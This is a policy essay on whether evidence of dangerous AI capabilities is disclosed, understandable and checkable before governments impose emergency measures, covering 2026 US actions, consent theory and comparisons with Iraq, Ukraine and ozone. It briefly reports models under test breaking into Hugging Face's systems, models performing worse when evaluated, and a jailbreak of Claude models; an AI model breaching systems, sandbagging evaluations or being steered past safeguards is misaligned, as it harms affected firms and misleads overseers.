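# Making dangerous AI capabilities legible to the public before emergency measures are taken

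## What does it mean for an AI danger to be legible to the public?

A danger from artificial intelligence (AI) is legible to the public when the evidence for it has been disclosed, can be understood without technical training, and can be checked without relying only on the word of an interested party. Governments may one day impose sudden and highly disruptive restrictions on AI for reasons that only a few insiders can see. In a democracy, such a step calls for the consent of citizens or their elected representatives, meaning that they accept a measure they could have refused and whose main reasons they knew. People who have no access to the evidence can trust or distrust the officials who act on it, but they cannot consent in that sense.

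### Models, tests and thresholds

Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and operate software, whereas older systems did one job each. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is an example from September 2026. The cutoff for the frontier is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Lawmakers have often preferred a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) set its reporting threshold at 10^26. An auditor can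 count operations more easily than abilities, but the count is only a rough guide to danger. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and thresholds based on training don't count that extra computation.

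A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm. Shevlane (2023), writing for Google DeepMind in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, listed several that are still relevant: offensive hacking, skilful deception, manipulating people into harmful acts, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Shevlane also distinguished the harm a model could do from its inclination to do it. An evaluation is a structured test of either. A common one is the "capture the flag" exercise, where a contestant must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden token. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025, and a later OpenAI model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

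A threshold is a value, set in advance, that calls for a stated response. The leading developers have written their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of danger. The company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before releasing it, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only the goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

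Risk labels such as "High" mean different things at different companies. In a comparison by Bengio and colleagues, "High" at Meta means that the company will not release the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High for biological risk, in July 2025 with added safeguards. The public also had little say in where companies set their risk thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is tolerable. Companies can also change their thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the top level. There may be good technical reasons for a rewrite, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company kept its promise.

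### Emergency measures, from mild to severe

An emergency measure is a fast, coercive and disruptive restriction that a government imposes outside ordinary lawmaking. The effects range from inconvenience to disruption close to that of a national power cut. The measures below are ordered by how much activity they stop and how many people they affect.

| Measure | What stops | Who pays first | What the case for it rests on |
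|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Public access to a new model | The developer and waiting customers | Tests of a model that exists but that few outsiders have used |
| Forced withdrawal | Use of a model already on the market | Users and firms that rely on it | Tests of, or incidents with, a model that many outsiders have used |
| Blocked training run | The making of one new model | The developer and its investors | Extrapolation from earlier models |
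| General pause | Frontier training at every company | The whole industry, and people who would have gained from its products | A forecast about a class of models |
| Shutdown of computing centres | Existing services as well as new training | Anyone whose work depends on those centres | A judgement that the danger is imminent |

The middle rows of the table could be ordered differently, since a forced withdrawal hurts users the same day, while a blocked training run takes away something nobody has yet. The blocked run ranks higher because the state forbids a company to create a capability at all, and does so based on a prediction. The last column matters more for legibility than the exact ranking. It shows that the public can check less of the evidence as the measures grow harsher, except in the case of withdrawal, where outsiders have already had access to the model.

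So far companies have taken most of these steps voluntarily and in mild forms. OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August 2026. It had also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. These steps were not emergency measures because nobody forced OpenAI to take them, but the same delay would be one if a government ordered it. The US government has forced a withdrawal once, in June 2026, when it made Anthropic take down two of its Claude models. A general pause is still only a proposal, which an Anthropic blog post made in June when it called for a global one, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By mid-August the companies had settled on the softer word "pacing", and neither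 OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The forced closure of computing centres on safety grounds is still hypothetical.

### Disclosed, understandable, checkable

A danger signal is any observation, such as a test result, an incident or a trend, that helps show whether an AI system is dangerous. A signal can have one part of legibility without the others, and several examples of this came from Astra within a month.

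On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Most newspaper readers could follow the gist of the announcement, but they could not check it because the tests were internal, the model was unreleased, and OpenAI had only promised that government agencies and some AI safety organisations would also test the model.

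The evidence of 1 September was fuller but harder to understand. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI feared that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The private result is a nearly pure case of disclosure alone, since it means little to a layperson and outsiders do not have the test. Keeping a test private makes the score more reliable, because the answers are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders can't rerun it and have to take the score on trust.

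Outsiders can check one result from the same test more easily. While working on the 20 flaws, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about, and OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain the software. Those maintainers can confirm that the flaws are real without trusting OpenAI's scoring, but they cannot tell from the flaws alone whether a model found them unaided.

Publishing more does not by itself help the ordinary reader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, has 70 pages on subjects such as "monitorability" and "metagaming" before the assessment of dangerous capabilities, and most citizens would stop reading in the first chapter. Specialists can cross-check parts of the document because it includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private testing group. Both are third-party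 evaluators, meaning organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its evidence.

A danger can also be legible in some respects but not others. Suppose a company releases a model for anyone to download, and nobody has tested whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. Any competent laboratory could check, but until one does, there is no result to disclose or understand. Or suppose a model under test breaks into another firm's servers and the firm keeps quiet. The public could easily understand the incident but hasn't been told about it.

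Disclosure is the part of legibility that laws and company policies mostly address, and it is still patchy. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Much of what developers learn from their own tests also stays private. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Evidence transparency means publishing the evidence behind a judgement of risk so that readers can judge for themselves. It should have a limit, because a full account of how a model helped to design a weapon would itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has one section on redactions from its published risk reports and another on external review, which is the usual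 remedy when evidence cannot be published.

How much outside review helps depends on what the reviewer gets to see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often receive limited access and information, and little time. It proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal background information. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's inner workings and has comprehensive information about it. A statement that "independent experts tested the model" could describe either level, so "checkable" has to be a matter of degree. Since almost no citizen will ever run a test, it also has to mean that someone without a stake in the answer could run one, and that citizens can learn the result.

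### Publicity, fear and expert agreement

A danger can be widely publicized without being legible to the public. Much of the world's press covered the Hugging Face break-in, and readers learned that something alarming had happened, but the coverage did not enable them to judge how likely it was to happen again. Legibility also differs from fear. People can fear a danger without evidence, and they can look at good evidence and stay calm because they think the risk is worth taking. In the second case, people have properly considered a legible danger, and in a democracy they are entitled to that conclusion.

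Expert agreement comes closer to making a danger legible, since a layperson who cannot weigh the evidence can sensibly ask what most specialists think. But specialists can agree while hardly anyone else hears about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers around the world agree on, lists among its limitations the absence of an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion who do not use the internet.

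The word "legible" has a narrower use in AI safety circles. The LessWrong essay *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies it to problems that company leaders and policymakers find obvious or understandable, and assumes that those leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while such a problem remains unsolved. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that leaders can understand a danger and go ahead anyway because competitors will. Similarly, making a danger legible to the public makes informed consent or refusal possible but doesn't guarantee either.

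### Four dates for comparing cases

Societies have faced slow-to-see dangers before, and comparing those cases with AI requires some fixed points. Four dates will do:

- the warning date, when experts first published a serious warning, with a reason for it that other experts could assess;
- the measurement date, when someone first made a measurement that outsiders could check;
- the acceptance date, when most of the public came to accept that the danger was real;
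- the binding date, when the first legally binding measure against the danger took effect.

The recognition lag is the time from the warning date to the acceptance date. If the measurement falls between the two, the lag consists of a research period, from warning to measurement, and a persuasion period, from measurement to acceptance. Separating them is useful because better tests shorten the research period, while clearer publication or more trusted checkers might shorten the persuasion period.

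The dates don't have to fall in that order. An instrument can detect a danger that nobody predicted, so measurement can come before warning. If the public fears a danger before experts do, the lag is negative. A government can also bind companies before most voters accept the danger. Any consent then rests on elected representatives who knew the reasons and could have voted no.

AI hacking shows how hard it can be to date the warning, measurement, law and acceptance of a danger. The warning could date from Shevlane's article of May 2023, though some would choose an earlier date. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores of 2025 don't count as a checkable measurement, because the company graded its own models. A better candidate is a competition, described by Bengio and colleagues, in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, so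 if the act counts, law came before measurement. But the act covers far more than hacking, and a reader who wants a law aimed specifically at AI hacking would pick a later date. The acceptance date depends on opinion polls and on how pollsters word the question.

### The dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The dilemma is harder for the public, because evidence that satisfies a minister's advisers must still be put in a form that an ordinary person can understand and check.

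Early evidence about AI is weak as well as technical. Models can get test answers right by using shortcuts that would not work elsewhere, so a score may overstate their abilities. A score may also understate them, because some models have performed worse in experiments when being evaluated than in other settings, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. This is partly why developers write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. A careful scientist would use the same phrase, but a sceptical voter takes it to mean that the company does not know.

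The public has little time to debate a model before its successor arrives. OpenAI published Astra's system card twenty-seven days after its first notice about the model, whereas major legislation usually takes years. By November Astra had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so a debate that took even one season to start would have been about the previous model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the successor's system card, which gives it a Critical rating for hacking and High ratings for biological and chemical danger and for AI self-improvement.

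The evidence that persuades nearly everyone tends to be an event. A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of a larger danger. It needs little explanation, but nobody can choose when one happens, people may get hurt, and if the danger moves fast, there may be no time between the first convincing event and the catastrophe. Acting without a warning shot risks responding to a false alarm, a warning of a danger that is absent. That could deprive people of services they depend on, and it would give them a reason to ignore the next warning.

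Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) observe in *Artificial Canaries* that a technology's effects are hard to foresee before it is in use, and that afterwards it may be too late to shape them. They propose that experts list the milestones on the way to a major advance, map how these depend on one another, and pick out the ones that many others depend on. Each of these "canaries" would serve as a risk indicator, a regularly published measure meant to show whether a danger is rising, and would give the public time to debate the advance before it arrived. The proposal relies on the experts' map being roughly right. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that experts disagree substantially about when AI will reach important capabilities, and they offer the method as a prototype.

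## Do emergency measures need evidence that the public can check?

The argument that they do has four premises:

- Emergency measures impose large costs on people who did not choose them.
- A democratic government needs consent to impose such costs.
- People can consent only if they have access to the main reasons.
- Reasons that nobody independent can check do not amount to access.

If all four hold, a government that closes computing centres because of secret test results acts without consent, even if the results are correct and most voters approve.

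The premise about burdens on the public is solid for harsh measures and weaker for mild ones. Few people would notice a two-week delay to a new model, whereas closing computing centres would cut hospitals, banks and employers off from software they use every day. The argument therefore works best if people may ask for better evidence the more a measure disrupts their lives. This is difficult for governments because the harshest measures usually rest on the evidence that is hardest to check.

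Requiring consent is compatible with the heavy burdens that governments impose every day without asking anyone, because citizens can consent to a rule through their representatives without voting on each use of it. When central bankers raise interest rates or health officers order quarantines, they use powers that legislators gave them beforehand, in statutes that voters could read. People who think an official has misused a power can go to court. This kind of consent seems good enough for AI too, provided the lawmakers had something like the actual use in mind.

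Medicine shows why the reasons matter. A patient who signs a form for an operation without hearing the diagnosis has agreed to trust the surgeon, and doctors do not regard that as informed consent. Trust may be enough for a small or reversible procedure. Before a serious one, the patient can ask for a second opinion, which is useful only if the second doctor is independent of the first and can see the scan. The premise about checking amounts to the same right for a whole population, with independent experts able to examine the evidence so that each person does not have to.

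### How an issue becomes an emergency

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a matter of security through an act of speech. Someone with standing, usually a member of a government, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value and that the ordinary rules are too slow to save it. The book calls this a "securitizing move". The issue becomes an emergency only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The audience doesn't have to back a particular measure, but enough people must accept the threat for leaders to justify breaking the normal rules.

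People are more likely to accept the case for emergency measures when the speaker has authority and follows a familiar script of a threat, a point of no return and a way out. They are also more likely to accept it when the threat resembles things they already fear, such as tanks or polluted water. A benchmark score is poor evidence of AI danger in this respect. A model breaking into a company's servers is better, because people already understand burglary.

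A false claim can meet all of these conditions, and an audience may accept a claim out of fear, loyalty or habit, so acceptance in this sense is not yet democratic consent. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described how emergencies come about without recommending them. They generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them. Critics such as Thierry Balzacq have also complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is. This is a difficulty with AI, where the people who must be convinced could be the voters, a few members of Congress or one company's lawyers.

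According to the theory, once people accept that a whole field, such as nuclear weapons, is a matter of security, officials can also handle it in secret without arguing for each decision. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde held that in a democracy the government must still explain publicly why it will withhold the details from then on. This is a much weaker requirement than independent checking, but it is a useful minimum standard for judging what the United States did in 2026.

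### The United States, June to November 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The public therefore knew that there would be a threshold and that the test behind it would be secret. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. One clause ruled out using that part of the order to create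 a mandatory licence.

In the same month, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on the models it examined while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reported halt and noted how much of the new testing would be classified. The reported pause came just before the public most needed a government tester's findings.

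At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. It allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that officials had never before used the export-control authority behind the directive to restrict access to an AI model. If so, the lawmakers who created that authority had probably not meaningfully consented to this use of it.

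The public learned about the reasons mostly from the company and from leaks. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. By its account, the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), from the risk-analysis firm RANE, gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5, and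 the White House worried that China could gain access to the model.

An outsider could in principle have settled part of this disagreement. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and anyone with the code and the prompt could test that. But Anthropic's statement included neither, and the order had just removed access to Fable, which a tester would have needed for the comparison. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the finding look trivial. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. That is relevant, but it doesn't rule out a narrow method that matters. The public had no published accusation to compare with Anthropic's detailed denial.

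The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In its letter, the department cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models (Cybersecurity News, 2026). It also cited a new assessment of "diversion risk", the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and kept the right to reimpose the controls. Users could not check why a danger that had justified shutting Fable down in an evening had become tolerable eighteen days later. The safeguards may have improved, the original assessment may have been wrong, or the department may mainly have wanted Anthropic's cooperation. An informed voter would judge the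 June order very differently in each case.

While the Claude models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, citing security. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI disclosed the request in its launch announcement and objected to making this process the long-term default. The public knew about the restriction and who had asked for it, but had no test result showing that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous for general release. The administration approved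 a broad launch on 8 July.

Whether this was an emergency measure depends on how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The request came within two weeks of that order, which fits this reading, but nobody has published evidence that officials made such a threat. Just Security, a legal forum, pointed out that a mandatory permit scheme would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block a scheme without plausible statutory backing. An informal request is harder to challenge because, if the company agrees, there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

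The framework that the June order called for was ready by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, an official told reporters that although the framework was unclassified, that did not mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Some of the contents leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, left out models anyone can download, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry did not know what the thresholds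 were or who the trusted partners were.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right objected in a letter asking for publication, according to Semafor. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others, warned that unaccountable control of such a technology would probably reduce public trust in the government. A critic quoted in *SCOOP* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, argued that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction is a good one, because publishing the test could help developers train for it or help attackers learn what the government cannot detect. Publishing the rules on who decides, on what grounds and with what right of appeal would do neither.

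Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The text was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed basic facts outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

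The refusal became public in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examined the government's letter of 30 October and the attached list. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. The records included the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; 28 messages to AI companies identifying which partners could have early access to a model; and a draft executive order that the government cited as the record on its legal authority.

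The stated grounds included confidential business information, private legal advice and "grave damage" to national security. The Act's national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. A reader cannot tell whether the official was wrong or somebody later classified all or part of the document. The letter meets the minimum set by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde because the government gave public reasons for withholding the details, but it did so only after a lawsuit, and nobody outside the government can yet test those reasons.

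### Too fast and too technical

The best defence of the June order is that it had to be made quickly. If a trick had given a hostile state access to a dangerous model, every hour of public debate would have helped that state, and no minister could responsibly have consulted the public first. Similarly, a fire brigade may knock down a house without the owner's permission to stop a fire.

In an emergency, a government can act before it explains itself, but it owes the public an explanation soon afterwards. The Commerce Department had eighteen days before it lifted the order, and months after that, to publish an account of the jailbreak with the dangerous details removed. This can be done reasonably fast, since OpenAI and two independent groups published long analyses of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after it happened. But while the owner of a burned house can inspect the ashes,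 a danger that officials have averted leaves nothing to inspect unless somebody preserves the evidence at the time, including the prompts, the model's answers and the version of the model.

A legislature can also prepare for fast action by agreeing in advance on who may act and for how long, which is how emergency statutes work. Anthropic took this position while complying with the order, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

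Another objection is that a government gains little from showing the public its tests, because most voters cannot read a system card and many will decide by party or mood. This is largely true of voters, but the argument for consent does not require them to check the evidence themselves. They can rely on others to check it, though they then have to tell reliable checkers from unreliable ones, a hard problem they already face with doctors, engineers and judges.

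Some of the questions are also less technical than they look. The central question in the June dispute was whether the trick let Fable do anything dangerous that a rival model sold to the public could not already do. A juror could follow two experts arguing about that. If the government had good evidence, it chose not to make a case that the public could have understood.

### Leaving it to elected officials

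A more serious objection is that somebody must see the evidence, but elected representatives can do so on the public's behalf. Voters choose legislators partly to avoid having to study such things themselves. Legislators can read classified material and punish a government that exaggerates. On this view, the public consents through its representatives and doesn't need to see the test results.

The objection is sound in principle, but it does not justify the US arrangements of 2026. According to Protect Democracy, Congress had not seen the framework either, and senators were still writing letters to find out what the policy was. One letter, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that testing frontier models properly requires a framework set by statute. Delegation would work through such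 an annex in practice, with the public seeing the rules and the general case while its representatives see the rest.

Delegation can fail even when representatives have access to the evidence, as it did before the Iraq war. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The estimate recorded that State Department analysts doubted the nuclear claim, and that Energy Department experts thought some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. The public got a shorter paper, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had left many of the doubts out of it. The House authorised force by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives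 had read beyond the five-page summary of the classified estimate.

On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council with satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile weapons laboratories. The story of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made it up. German intelligence was handling him, and American officers had not been able to question him properly. When the invasion started in March, about seven in ten Americans supported it in Gallup's polling. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles. Although the threat did not exist, the move had succeeded completely in the terms of securitization theory, because the audience was willing and Congress had voted for it.

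Some of the evidence could be checked, though. Washington had given the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that they were not authentic. By then UN inspectors had visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles, and they asked for more time. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Independent checkers had given the right answer before the war, but it made no difference because the governments involved had already committed themselves. So a check protects consent only if its result arrives while a negative finding can still stop or reverse the measure.

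The US government took a different approach in late 2021, when it began releasing intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The first release was a document, published by the Washington Post on 3 December, that included satellite images and an estimate of up to 175,000 troops. Outsiders could check much of this because commercial satellite companies photographed the same camps and people living near the railways posted videos of tanks on the move. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

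The public could not check other claims in the same campaign any more than it could check Powell's. On 3 February a State Department spokesman announced that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for invasion. When a reporter asked for evidence, the spokesman replied in effect that the announcement was the evidence, and the reporter brought up Iraq. Allied governments that accepted the troop counts still disagreed about what the troops were for. French officials thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine, but the head of the French armed forces conceded in March that the Americans had been right.

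The troops correspond to an AI model's abilities, and the Kremlin's intentions to a forecast of what will happen next. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test of its abilities, but nobody can check a forecast that way, and the harshest measures depend on forecasts. American officials made their forecast specific and put it on record before the event, so within weeks everyone could see whether it had come true. A government that expects an AI danger could likewise state what it expects a model to do, and by when. But the Ukrainian precedent was an easy test of consent, because President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, and the public was not yet facing a large sacrifice when it heard the warnings.

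### Panic and abuse of power

Some people who take AI danger seriously would rather keep the public out of it, because frightened people might panic or demand something foolish. Katja Grace, who is known for large surveys of AI researchers about the technology's future, argued in November 2026 that involving the public is not very dangerous. Disaster research gives her view some support. Sociologists since Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s have found that people in fires, floods and earthquakes seldom panic and more often help each other. This finding may not apply fully to a warning about AI, which, unlike a flood, gives people no obvious action to take.

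Ukraine shows what can happen when a leader withholds a warning to keep people calm. In January 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that foreign warnings of a Russian invasion were causing panic and damaging the economy. He told the Washington Post that August that spelling out the danger earlier would have cost the country about seven billion dollars a month. Many Ukrainians were angry, since some could have moved their families or stored supplies. An earlier warning would have helped them prepare but also caused them real economic loss, and Zelensky chose between the two for them without telling them.

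Frightened governments may do more harm than frightened crowds. An essay in New Humanist, a British magazine, argues that fear of superintelligent AI could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that such laws tend to outlast the panic. Experts might then dismiss public input, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries because "extinction has no appeals process". The essay still calls for governments to act, but through law that people can read and challenge, and it criticizes even the EU's AI Act for having no firm expiry dates. Secrecy doesn't address this worry about how officials use public fear, because they can misuse a secret emergency at least as easily as a public one.

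With no published rules, the Center for American Progress argues, an administration could make its own party's national committee a trusted partner, with early access to the best models before an election, and leave the other party out. Or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center is a political opponent of the administration. It also concedes in the same article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the public can't rule out such abuses, which also hurts an honest administration, because it can't prove that it behaved properly.

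### What waiting costs

The hardest objection is that checking takes time, and the harm could come first. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change and might not get as long with AI. In the journal Science, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others have called for expert agencies with the authority to act swiftly on frontier models. A government that spends a month on independent review may act too late to prevent a permanent catastrophe, and the people it failed to protect would probably not think that respecting their right to consent had justified the delay.

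A rough calculation shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose insiders assign probability *p* to a danger being real, the catastrophe would do harm *H*, and the emergency measure would itself do harm *C*. If the danger is not real, a check would reveal this with probability *q*. If it is real, the catastrophe would happen before the check is finished with probability *r*. Waiting for the check avoids an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *q* × *C*, because it sometimes prevents a pointless measure. It adds an expected harm of *p* × *r* × *H*, because sometimes the catastrophe comes first. Waiting is better only if the harm it avoids is larger than the harm it adds.

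If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the emergency measure, the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a check would catch half of all false alarms, then waiting for the check avoids an average of 45% of the harm the measure would do. Waiting is then worthwhile only if a real danger has less than about a 0.45% chance of causing disaster during the check. If the danger has a 1% chance of being real, that limit rises to about 5%. People who expect extreme harm soon will therefore nearly always want to act first, and people who doubt the danger will nearly always want to wait. Both can be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. The calculation overstates the case for waiting in one respect, because it ignores the chance that the checkers wrongly give the all-clear.

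The calculation also favours acting first in other ways. The cost *C* should include the damage to the credibility of the next warning if this one proves false, and the powers that officials may keep afterwards. More importantly, the estimates of *p* and *r* come from insiders whose evidence nobody else has seen, and who could justify any measure by choosing the probabilities in secret. In 2002 the people who argued that America could not wait for proof also supplied the estimate of the threat.

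A government can also impose the measure at once for a short fixed period and check the evidence while it is in force. This limits the initial restriction to a few weeks without delaying the response to the danger. It works well for withdrawing a model or delaying its release. It works less well for shutting down computing centres, where even a few weeks could do serious damage, or when checking the evidence would take longer than the public could tolerate the measure. By this standard, the speed of the June order was defensible. The eighteen days that followed would have been long enough to give a third-party evaluator the report, the code and a working copy of Fable, and to publish a finding on whether the danger was real.

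## Why was ozone depletion acted on sooner than climate change?

Checking the evidence for a danger usually takes far longer than eighteen days. For ozone depletion and climate change it took years, and laypeople could not see either danger directly. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) lists what the two problems share: many countries release the gases responsible, the gases stay in the air so long that the harm is hard to reverse, and no country can solve either problem alone. Yet emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95% under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising. If governments acted on ozone because people could understand and check the evidence, making AI dangers legible should help a great deal. If they acted because the remedy was cheap, legibility would help less, since shutting down computing centres would be very expensive.

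### Ozone, 1974 to 1988

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The main chemicals that damaged this layer were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam because they were cheap, non-toxic and almost completely unreactive.

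In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland explained in the journal Nature why that last property was a problem. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

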